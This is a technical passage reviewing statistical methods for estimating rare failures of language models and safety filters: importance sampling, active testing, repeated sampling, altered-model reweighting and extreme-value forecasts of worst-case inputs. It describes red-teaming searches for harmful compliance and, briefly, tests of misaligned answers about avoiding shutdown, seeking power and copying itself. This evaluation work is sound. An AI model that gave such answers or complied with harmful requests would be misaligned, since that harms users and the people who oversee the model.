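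The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding a triggering input. Its main version records the model's internal activations on random inputs, just before the model calculates its output. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to register 1-in-a-billion events. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

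Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Adjusting tokens separately worked better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because some failures are too hard to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no practical search would find an input that gives a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

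They also point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the weights. This was easy in their experiments because they drew each input token independently from a known distribution, but a red team's messages don't come from a known distribution.

The ranking of the two approaches depends on how the estimates are scored. Many of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling estimates were zero, where their scoring rule is undefined, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. They scored the unadjusted estimates on the same tests with a rule that allows zeros, and activation extrapolation was the strongest of the earlier methods.

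Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the survivors, moves the copies at random, and repeats. The final estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage, so nine stages with one in ten surviving give 1 in a billion. With roughly equal penalties for estimates that were too high or too low, the method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error for a safety test.

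Wu and Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes the distribution of a network's activations by its averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics, and calculates how each layer changes them. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. However, the networks had random weights and the inputs followed a normal distribution. The method has no comparable guarantees for trained networks.

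None of this work can yet estimate the filter's failure rate. The filter could answer with a single token, as in these experiments, but whether that answer is a failure depends on what the message means. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution and a second model's verdict as the event whose probability is estimated. That would make the problem formal, but it would measure failures on generated messages, as judged by a model.

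### Letting a model choose what people label

The weights are also easy to calculate when the developer samples from the log itself, because the developer sets each message's chance of selection. Active testing uses a second model, called a surrogate, to set those chances, so that people mostly label inputs the tested model is likely to get wrong.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, start with a pool of $N$ unlabelled inputs and a budget of $M$ labels. At step $m$ they draw an input that nobody has labelled yet, with a probability $q_m$ proportional to the loss the surrogate expects there. (The loss measures how wrong an answer is. For the filter it would be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.) The estimated average loss is

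$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1+g_m\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the input drawn at step $m$, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the chance that input would have had if all the remaining ones were equally likely. The factor $g_m = (N-M)/(N-m)$ allows for the fact that nobody labels the same input twice. With purely random selection, $q_m$ equals $u_m$, so all the weights $v_m$ equal 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. When the pool is much larger than the budget, an input with a tenth of the usual chance of selection counts about ten times. The estimate is correct on average even with a bad surrogate, provided every input has some chance of selection.

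On four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the typical error was 32 percent lower than with random selection. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter version.

The method did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews on which the target seemed most badly wrong and found that three-quarters were mislabeled in the dataset. A good surrogate leads people to inputs with surprising labels, and many of those labels are mistakes.

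*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these weights didn't help when models wrote out full answers instead of choosing a category. If the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the target, the question had a small chance of selection and a large weight, and a few such questions could dominate the estimate. The method did no better than random selection, even with a better measure of uncertainty.

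They returned to strata instead. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the questions go into five strata according to how much the meaning of its answers varies. The best way to divide a fixed number of labels, which Neyman worked out, is

$$m_h \propto N_h\,\sigma_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in stratum $h$ and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the loss within it. Nobody knows $\sigma_h$ before labelling, so they estimate it from how consistently the surrogate answers. This saved between 15 and 28 percent of the labels on four benchmarks, with an average of 22.9 percent.

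The savings are modest partly because the method adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, which prevents a stratum that looks easy from getting almost no labels. The estimate can't exceed 0.5, so a question in the riskiest stratum is at most 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one in the safest. For the filter, if one clear message in 100,000 fails, Neyman's formula would make a message in an unusual format about 31 times as likely to be selected as a clear one. Adding the constant is still sensible, because a developer who entered the observed failure rate of zero for the clear stratum would otherwise give it no labels.

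### Adding model labels to human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's labels in the estimate itself. A model judge labels a large random sample of $N$ messages, and people label a small one of $n$. The estimate is the judge's average plus a correction for its mistakes:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c\,\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - c\,\hat y_i\right).$$

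Here $y$ is a person's label, $\hat y$ is the judge's label, and each is 1 for a failure. In the original method, $c$ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses $c$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a $c$ near zero and has little effect on the estimate.

How many human labels this saves depends on how closely the two kinds of label agree. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives the relevant formula for large samples. With unlimited labels from the judge, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the two,

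$$\rho^2 = \frac{(r-f)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{q(1-q)},$$

where, as in the Rogan–Gladen formula, $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $r$ is the share of failures the judge catches, $f$ is its false-alarm rate, and $q$ is the share of all messages it flags. The table applies the formula to a judge that catches 95 percent of failures.

| True failure rate | Judge's false-alarm rate | Human labels saved |
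|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 90% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 46% |

A judge that is right 90% of the time on a hard benchmark is almost useless for the filter, because only about one in 200 of the messages it flags is a real failure.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a different estimate, which restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent, and a stratified version reduced it by up to about 30 percent. If the range is wrong, the estimate will have some bias. At the filter's failure rate, a mistake about the judge's false-alarm rate would cause about 20,000 times as much bias as an equal mistake about the share of failures the judge catches.

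The same judge is still useful for screening. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends having the judge score everything and collecting more human ratings where its scores predict them poorly. For the filter, the developer could treat flagged and unflagged messages as separate strata. With Neyman allocation, sampling about 9,350 flagged and 21,350 unflagged messages would give the same standard error as sampling 300,000 messages at random, with about 90 percent fewer messages.

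According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. A developer who wants to use each new failure to choose what to label next needs one of the recent extensions that drop this assumption.

Even the 90 percent saving applies only to the standard error. The judge fails to flag about 25 of the filter's 500 daily misses, and a sample of 21,350 unflagged messages has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 14 in 100,000 on what the unflagged messages add to the failure rate. That is higher than the limit of 8.2 in 100,000 that the 300,000 random messages gave for all failures together.

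## Estimating how often one input produces a bad output

All the estimates so far come from running the filter once on each message. With enough random messages, this measures the overall failure rate reasonably well, but it reveals almost nothing about how often the filter fails on any particular message.

Suppose the filter is a language model that writes a few sentences of reasoning before it decides, and picks its words partly at random. When someone writes "Mum's chest hurts and her left arm's gone numb", the filter passes the message on 9,999 times out of 10,000. The other time, its reasoning settles on a pulled muscle and it does nothing. The elicitation probability of this message, the $p(x)$ of the earlier formula, is 1 in 10,000. (A filter that answered with a single token would need no sampling, because the model's own probability for the wrong token would be the elicitation probability.)

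A developer who runs the message once will almost certainly see a correct answer. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p(x))^k.$$

| Tries | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If 300 people a day send messages that the filter handles this way, the filter has a 95 percent chance of missing at least one within 100 days. By the rule of three, 100 correct answers in a row show only that the probability of the input producing a bad output is below about 3 percent.

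### What repeated sampling finds

Researchers summarise repeated tries with either pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, or pass^k, the chance that all of them are. If a model gets a question right 90 percent of the time, four tries give a pass@k of 99.99 percent and a pass^k of about 66 percent. Pass@k is useful to someone who can check the answers and keep the best one, but the emergency filter gets only one chance per message, so its developer cares about pass^k.

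Kelly and colleagues measured consistency across repeated tries and close variants of easy questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all four variants of a question right on all four tries only 61 percent of the time. The actual drop was smaller, which fits how errors clustered on particular questions in the same test.

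Broadwater's stress test took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories and collected 100 answers to each prompt at temperature 0, where a model should nearly always pick its most likely word. The results for two small models depended heavily on the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
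| Harmful answers, and answers that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these, and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often hedged without refusing, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes wrote nonsense, so each wider definition of a bad output counts against one model but not the other. Unclear refusals need the most care because the judge, GPT-4o mini, had to apply a strict rule that any answer to a harmful request must refuse explicitly. Broadwater reviewed 100 random verdicts by hand and recommends a closer check of this category, but doesn't report one.

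On a shallow test with three answers per prompt, the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, which made them look much safer than repeated sampling with 100 answers per prompt did. The smaller sample can't explain the difference, because it makes the average noisier but doesn't systematically lower the failure rate. The scoring gave half a point for an unclear refusal, so Gemma's answers under repeated sampling would score about 0.88, and chance would rarely move a score based on three answers per prompt by more than 0.03. The two tests probably scored the answers differently. A shallow test can still miss prompts that fail only occasionally. For all four models in the study, the share of prompts with no failures was lower under repeated sampling.

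Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough to estimate rates of several percent, but 50 answers have only a 0.5 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. Between the same two methods, the share rose from 1.6 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 18 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

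These figures are very sensitive to errors by the judge, which was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of the requests would seem to produce harm even if the model refused every time. Olmo's figure was only 18 percent, which suggests that the judge made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's refusals. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, they can't have exceeded about 2 in 100,000 replies. A request with a single flagged reply in 10,000 is still weak evidence until a person has read that reply.

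### Measuring failures where they are common

Running each of the 2,000 boundary inputs 10,000 times would take 20 million runs. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by measuring how often the failure occurs in a related version of the model where it is common, then using that rate to estimate the rate in the deployed model. A developer may already have such a version, for example a checkpoint saved before the last round of safety training.

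One way to estimate the deployed model's failure rate is to reweight replies drawn from the altered version. This is importance sampling again, but the developer samples replies instead of messages. The weight of each failing reply is its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered version gives a particular bad reply 20 percent of the time, and the deployed model gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 replies from the altered version, it appears about 100 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developer sampled 500 replies from the deployed model instead, the chance of seeing the failure even once would be about 5 percent.

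The weights are much easier to get here than for user messages, because a developer with full access to both models can calculate the exact probability of any reply.

The other way is for the developer to measure the failure rate in several versions between the altered model and the deployed one, then extrapolate to the deployed model. If three evenly spaced versions miss the chest-pain message 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent of the time, and the deployed model is one step further on, the estimate is 0.01 percent.

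### How the estimators work

Angell and colleagues use reweighting. They steer the deployed model towards the failure as it writes, and choose the steering strength that should make the estimate most precise. They assume that the steered model can write every harmful reply the deployed model can, and that it writes the important ones often enough for them to appear in a small sample.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also reweight in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but they train a separate altered version of the model for each event they measure. This requires a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, plus a penalty for straying from the original model. The estimate is reliable only if the signal favours all the main ways the event can happen.

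*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* mainly extrapolates. The method uses two checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, which define a path of models on which the failure gets steadily rarer. A scan without any labels picks one point on the path, and the developer labels 1,024 replies there. The token probabilities of the failing replies show how quickly each of them becomes rarer along the path, and their average gives the slope $s$. If a share $\hat p_*$ of the batch fails and the deployed model is $d$ steps away, the estimate is

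$$\hat p = \hat p_*\,e^{-sd}.$$

With a failure rate of 12 percent, a slope of 1.5 and a distance of 5.5, this gives an estimate of about 3 in 100,000. The method assumes that the slope is constant over the whole distance. A slope 10 percent too low would more than double the estimate.

Pernice and Aranguri (May 2026) interpolate between the deployed model and a less cautious variant. They measure how often each of several mixtures of the two complies with a harmful request, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only mixtures that comply less than half the time. They acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

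*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics that doesn't require altering the model. The technique starts from an ordinary reply, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring replies with more of the property of interest. After many rounds at different strengths of this preference, the method reweights the samples to recover the original distribution. It needs a score that changes gradually from ordinary replies to extreme ones, and enough rounds to reach every kind of extreme reply.

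| Method | Tested on | Direct check | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five models with harmful requests | 10,000 replies per request | Close on most requests with 1,000 samples each |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, 319 events | Separately calculated reference rates | With 128 samples, typically within a factor of 15 in 95% of runs (GPT-2, events rarer than 1 in 10 million) |
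| ALE | Qwen3-8B writing short pieces of code | Direct counts with at least five failures | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests | 100,000 replies per request | Ranked requests as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many replies |
| Dorman and colleagues | A very small model that writes children's stories | 4.2 million direct samples | Doubling the run changed some tail estimates by nearly their own size |

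### How good the checks are

Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. But 10,000 direct samples are barely enough to measure such a rate. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures in that many samples, and the comparison leaves out requests with no failures. Even ten failures in 10,000 samples are compatible with any rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The agreement between the method's estimates and the direct counts is good evidence for rates around 1 in 1,000 and above. Some of the published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and no direct count could confirm them.

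Yang and colleagues solved this problem by choosing events whose rates they could calculate. In most of their tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the text. At every step, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an estimate of the event's rate, even from texts that never contain the token. For the rarest such events, the reference rates had a standard error of about 1 percent.

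These tests are less realistic, though. The presence of a token is not a safety failure, and the researchers could use the token's probability as the training signal. A developer has no equally good signal for whether the filter's reasoning dismissed a heart attack.

Training also takes a lot of computation, at 38,400 generated texts for each single-token event. In one set of tests on GPT-2, the event was three words appearing in a given order. When the event happened about once in 400 texts, the method took around 60 times as much computation as direct sampling, including training. At 1 in 10,000, it still took more than twice as much. It began to take less than direct sampling at about 1 in 30,000, and took 35 times less at 1 in 800,000. For the chest-pain message, a developer would do better to run the filter directly.

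Pernice and Aranguri tested how well their method ranks requests, rather than how accurate its estimates are. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 tries. Their score is the chance that a request from the group with a compliant reply gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The ranking is useful for deciding which requests to worry about, but the published results don't show how far off the estimated rates are. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they compared it with drew all its replies from the less cautious variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues consider essential.

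Dorman and colleagues used a story-writing model, which let them generate millions of completions, and measured how hard the text was to read. Direct sampling can confirm their estimates only where it finds examples, so it cannot confirm those in the far tail. Based on the effect of doubling the run, they conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later tried the technique on their own token events, giving it 38 percent more computation than their own method. It was accurate for moderately common events but never produced one rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor, but they had reference rates to compare the estimates against, which makes this a stronger check than the original study could offer.

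### When the altered model fails in different ways

All the methods that alter the model can underestimate the failure rate if the altered model fails for different reasons than the deployed one. Suppose the altered filter mostly misses the chest-pain message because it classifies it as a joke, while the deployed filter misses it because it attributes the pain to a pulled muscle. A sample of 500 replies from the altered filter might contain 200 that treat the message as a joke, which all get tiny weights, and none that mention a pulled muscle. The reweighted estimate would be far too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal the problem.

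ALE provides the best evidence on how serious this is. On 12 harder coding targets, it measured how many of the deployed model's known failures also appeared, as the same program, among the altered model's failures. The table shows five of these targets. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count.

| Direct count per 100,000 | Known failures that the altered model also wrote | Extrapolated estimate / direct count | Reweighted estimate / direct count |
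|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

When the altered model wrote none of the known failures, reweighting gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another. Extrapolation did better in both cases because it depends on the overall trend continuing, even if the particular failures don't appear. But one extrapolated estimate was about eight times too low, and another was five times too high even though the altered model had written most of the known failures. The direct counts are also uncertain because each is based on only 5 to 21 failures, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the largest errors.

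In practice, a developer can't fill in the second column, because that takes the direct counts that the method is supposed to replace. ALE calculates both estimates from the same batch, and a large gap between them is a warning. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, because in the row with 8 failures per 100,000, both estimates were much too low but differed by a factor of only three. A developer who already has a few real failures can also calculate how likely the altered model was to write each of them.

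The other studies offer less on this point. Angell and colleagues blend the deployed model back into the altered one, or let it finish replies that the altered one has started. Both methods give every possible reply some chance of appearing but, like defensive mixing of messages, don't make an unsuspected failure likely to appear. Their direct samples are more convincing because they came from the deployed model, so a common failure that steering had suppressed would have shown up as a disagreement.

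Yang and colleagues say that stable weights can't prove that the sample includes every important form of the event. A sample can look stable because it contains none of the neglected forms. Their penalty discourages the altered model from concentrating on a few forms, but the task still gets harder as the number of forms grows. For one set of three words, the method reduced the number of samples needed about 2,090-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order, and 196-fold when any order counted. Pernice and Aranguri don't report whether their mixtures and the deployed model produced similar harmful replies.

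Sampling only from the deployed model avoids the objection. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this by repeatedly shifting the sampling budget towards partly written replies that seem more likely to end in the failure. They report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. Their method still depends on recognising such replies early, so if the filter's reasoning looks sound until its last sentence, the extra samples will probably go to other replies.

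### Which inputs to sample repeatedly

Repeated sampling works well with human-labelled boundary inputs because the label applies to the message and stays valid for every sample. Once people agree that the chest-pain message reports an emergency, a script can check any number of the filter's decisions against that label. For a chatbot, a person or a judge has to read every new reply, so an estimator that needs fewer replies is much more useful.

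The developer might start by running each of the 2,000 boundary inputs 20 times. Inputs that fail every time are consistent mistakes, so the developer can start repairing them without more sampling. Inputs with disputed labels should wait until someone has settled the guidelines. An input that passes all 20 runs could still fail up to 14 percent of the time, so the developer has to decide which of these to run more times. The best candidates are messages that resemble many real ones and messages where a miss would be especially serious. For a system that people attack, the best candidates also include requests that someone could send again after a refusal.

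It makes sense to try other wordings of a message before running it thousands of times. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02 percent with the original wording to 45 percent with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful replies after fewer tries. A low probability for one wording therefore gives little assurance if users can express the same request in many ways.

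To turn probabilities for single messages into a failure rate, the developer averages the estimates $\hat p(x_i)$ over a random sample of $m$ real messages:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(x_i).$$

The same average over the generated boundary inputs describes only that set, for the reasons that apply to any generated sample. (Extrapolating from tested inputs to the worst untested ones takes a different kind of statistics.)

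Suppose the developer draws 1,000 real emergencies at random. The filter misses 40 of them every time, 20 of them half the time, and each of the other 940 once in 10,000 tries. The average miss rate is 5 percent, or about 501 misses a day among 10,000 emergencies. Running each message once would estimate this average with a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. Running each one thousands of times would only reduce the standard error to 0.65, because most of the uncertainty comes from which messages happen to be in the sample. Labelling 12 percent more messages and running each once would reduce it by the same amount.

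Very small probabilities hardly affect this average. If the developer's estimates for the 940 reliable messages had all come out ten times too high, the result would be 509 misses a day instead of 501. If the sample had happened to include only 35 of the messages that the filter always misses, and five more reliable ones instead, the result would fall by about 50 misses a day.

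## Forecasting the worst inputs from the highest observed scores

A developer can learn little about the worst input from an average over random inputs. The worst input may matter most for a system that people attack, because anyone who finds it can send it again. When traffic is heavy, usually nobody has tested that input, so the developer has to extrapolate to estimate how bad it is.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each input is to produce a failure. Some inputs have higher probabilities than others even if no tested input has produced a failure. They found that the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of inputs grows, so a small test can forecast how high it will get in a large deployment.

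If the emergency filter fails every time on some tested input, the highest failure probability is already 1 and there is nothing to forecast. So suppose the company has a later version of the filter that rarely fails on any message the developer has tried.

### Drawing the line

The developer draws 1,000 emergencies at random from the log and estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of each. The forecast then takes five steps, all with natural logarithms:

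1. Turn each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
2. Keep the ten highest scores.
3. Estimate how rare each of them is. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly 1 in 1,000, the next as 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other.
5. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, and turn the score found there back into a probability.

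The inner logarithm converts tiny probabilities to manageable numbers, so one in a million becomes 13.8 and one in 10,000 becomes 9.2. The outer logarithm lets the score rise without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so extending the line can never give a forecast probability above 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, which statisticians call the survival function. The fitted line is

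$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. One input in $n$ scores above the value at which $S = 1/n$. Since $\log(1/n) = -\log n$, that value satisfies $-\log n = a\psi + b$, so the forecast score is

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

and the forecast probability is $e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$.

This example uses two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. If one emergency in 100 has a $p$ of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 0.0001, then going from 100 to 1,000 emergencies reduces $-\log p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of emergencies reduces $-\log p$ by a third of its current value.

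| Emergencies | Time they take to arrive | $-\log p$ | Highest $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | | 13.8 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | | 9.2 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 days | 2.7 | 0.065 |

For this line, $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ is about −19.5. The paper's equation 5 has a sign error, with $\log n - b$ where it should have $\log n + b$. In this example, the misprinted formula would give 0.99 instead of 0.002 for the day's worst emergency.

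The same line also implies that about one emergency in 51,000, or one every five days, would have a $p$ above 1 percent. Jones and colleagues make this kind of forecast too, and they use the extended line to estimate the chance of at least one failure among $n$ inputs.

Even if the line were exactly right, the worst of a day's 10,000 emergencies would exceed the forecast 1-in-10,000 value on 63 percent of days, because the chance that all 10,000 stay below it is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or 37 percent. A developer who wants a value that the worst emergency will stay below on 95 percent of days can read the line at 1 in 200,000, which gives 0.027. This value accounts for random variation in the day's messages but not for errors in the line.

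### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types, whatever the distribution of the individual draws. The Fréchet type arises from heavy-tailed distributions, which keep producing enormous values, and the Weibull type arises when values have a hard upper limit. The Gumbel type lies between them and arises from distributions such as the normal and exponential.

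For a Gumbel-type tail, each fixed increase in the score divides the share of inputs above it by about the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. If one input in 1,000 scores above 5 and one in 10,000 above 6, then about one in 100,000 should score above 7.

The method uses only the 10 highest of the 1,000 scores because the theorem describes only the far tail. The other 990 scores mostly show how the filter handles ordinary messages. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, explains that estimators of this kind use only the small part of the sample that is relevant for extrapolation.

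The theorem does not imply that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that they are by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Taking the highest score from more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. This is a reason to try a straight line, but tests are needed to show whether it can be trusted.

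Ten points are too few to show whether the tail is straight. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, which is zero for a Gumbel-type tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot estimates used the 100 highest scores, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit.

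The result also depends on the scale. Zhou used a classifier to score the toxicity of four models' replies from 0 to 1. The top 5 percent of these scores looked very heavy-tailed for every model. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and looked at the top 1 percent, the tail index was between −0.18 and 0. For one model, even the unconverted scores had a heavy tail in the top 5 percent and a sharply limited one in the top 1 percent.

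With ten scores, the tail index has a standard error of about 0.3 by the usual formula. If the filter's true index were 0.3 and the slope at 1 in 1,000 were as measured, the worst of 100,000 emergencies would have a $p$ of about 0.2. If the index were −0.3, $p$ would be about 0.003. The straight line gives 0.017, and all three fit the ten points about equally well.

### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances for their main tests. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries per substance to draw out dangerous information. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all long outdated. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

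They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores are normally distributed and estimates their mean and spread from all of them. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one particular harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
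| Share of queries that make a telltale word likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of the harmful sentence in at least one reply (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The straight line did better on every row, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the starting sample from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29.

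The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Even a perfectly drawn line would be too low 63 percent of the time, for the reason given earlier, though Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. Their forecasts are therefore biased upward by more than a comparison with 50 percent suggests, which is better for a safety test than a downward bias.

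The errors on the multiple-choice questions were small because the task was easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. Each question had only two answers, so the probabilities were often large and had less room to vary. A developer most needs a forecast when no tested prompt has pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50 percent. In those cases, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

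Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a single pass through the model can calculate. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so this probability is far lower than the probability that it gives the information at all. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the telltale word. The forecasts missed the highest probability by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that it would stay at the highest value seen so far. This is encouraging, but the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and a reply can contain the word without giving useful instructions.

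Angell and colleagues have since combined extreme value theory with their own estimates of how often each query produces a harmful reply. They report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. Better estimates of $p$ remove one source of error, but the tail may still not be straight.

### Dividing a red-teaming budget

A developer can use the same lines to choose between search methods. Suppose the budget covers either 50,000 messages from a cheap generator or 5,000 from one that costs ten times as much per message. The developer tries 1,000 messages from each.

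| | Cheap generator | Expensive generator |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ of the 1-in-100 message | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| $p$ of the 1-in-1,000 message | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Messages the budget buys | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Forecast for the worst of them | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The expensive generator writes more dangerous messages, but the cheap one should find the worst one because it writes ten times as many.

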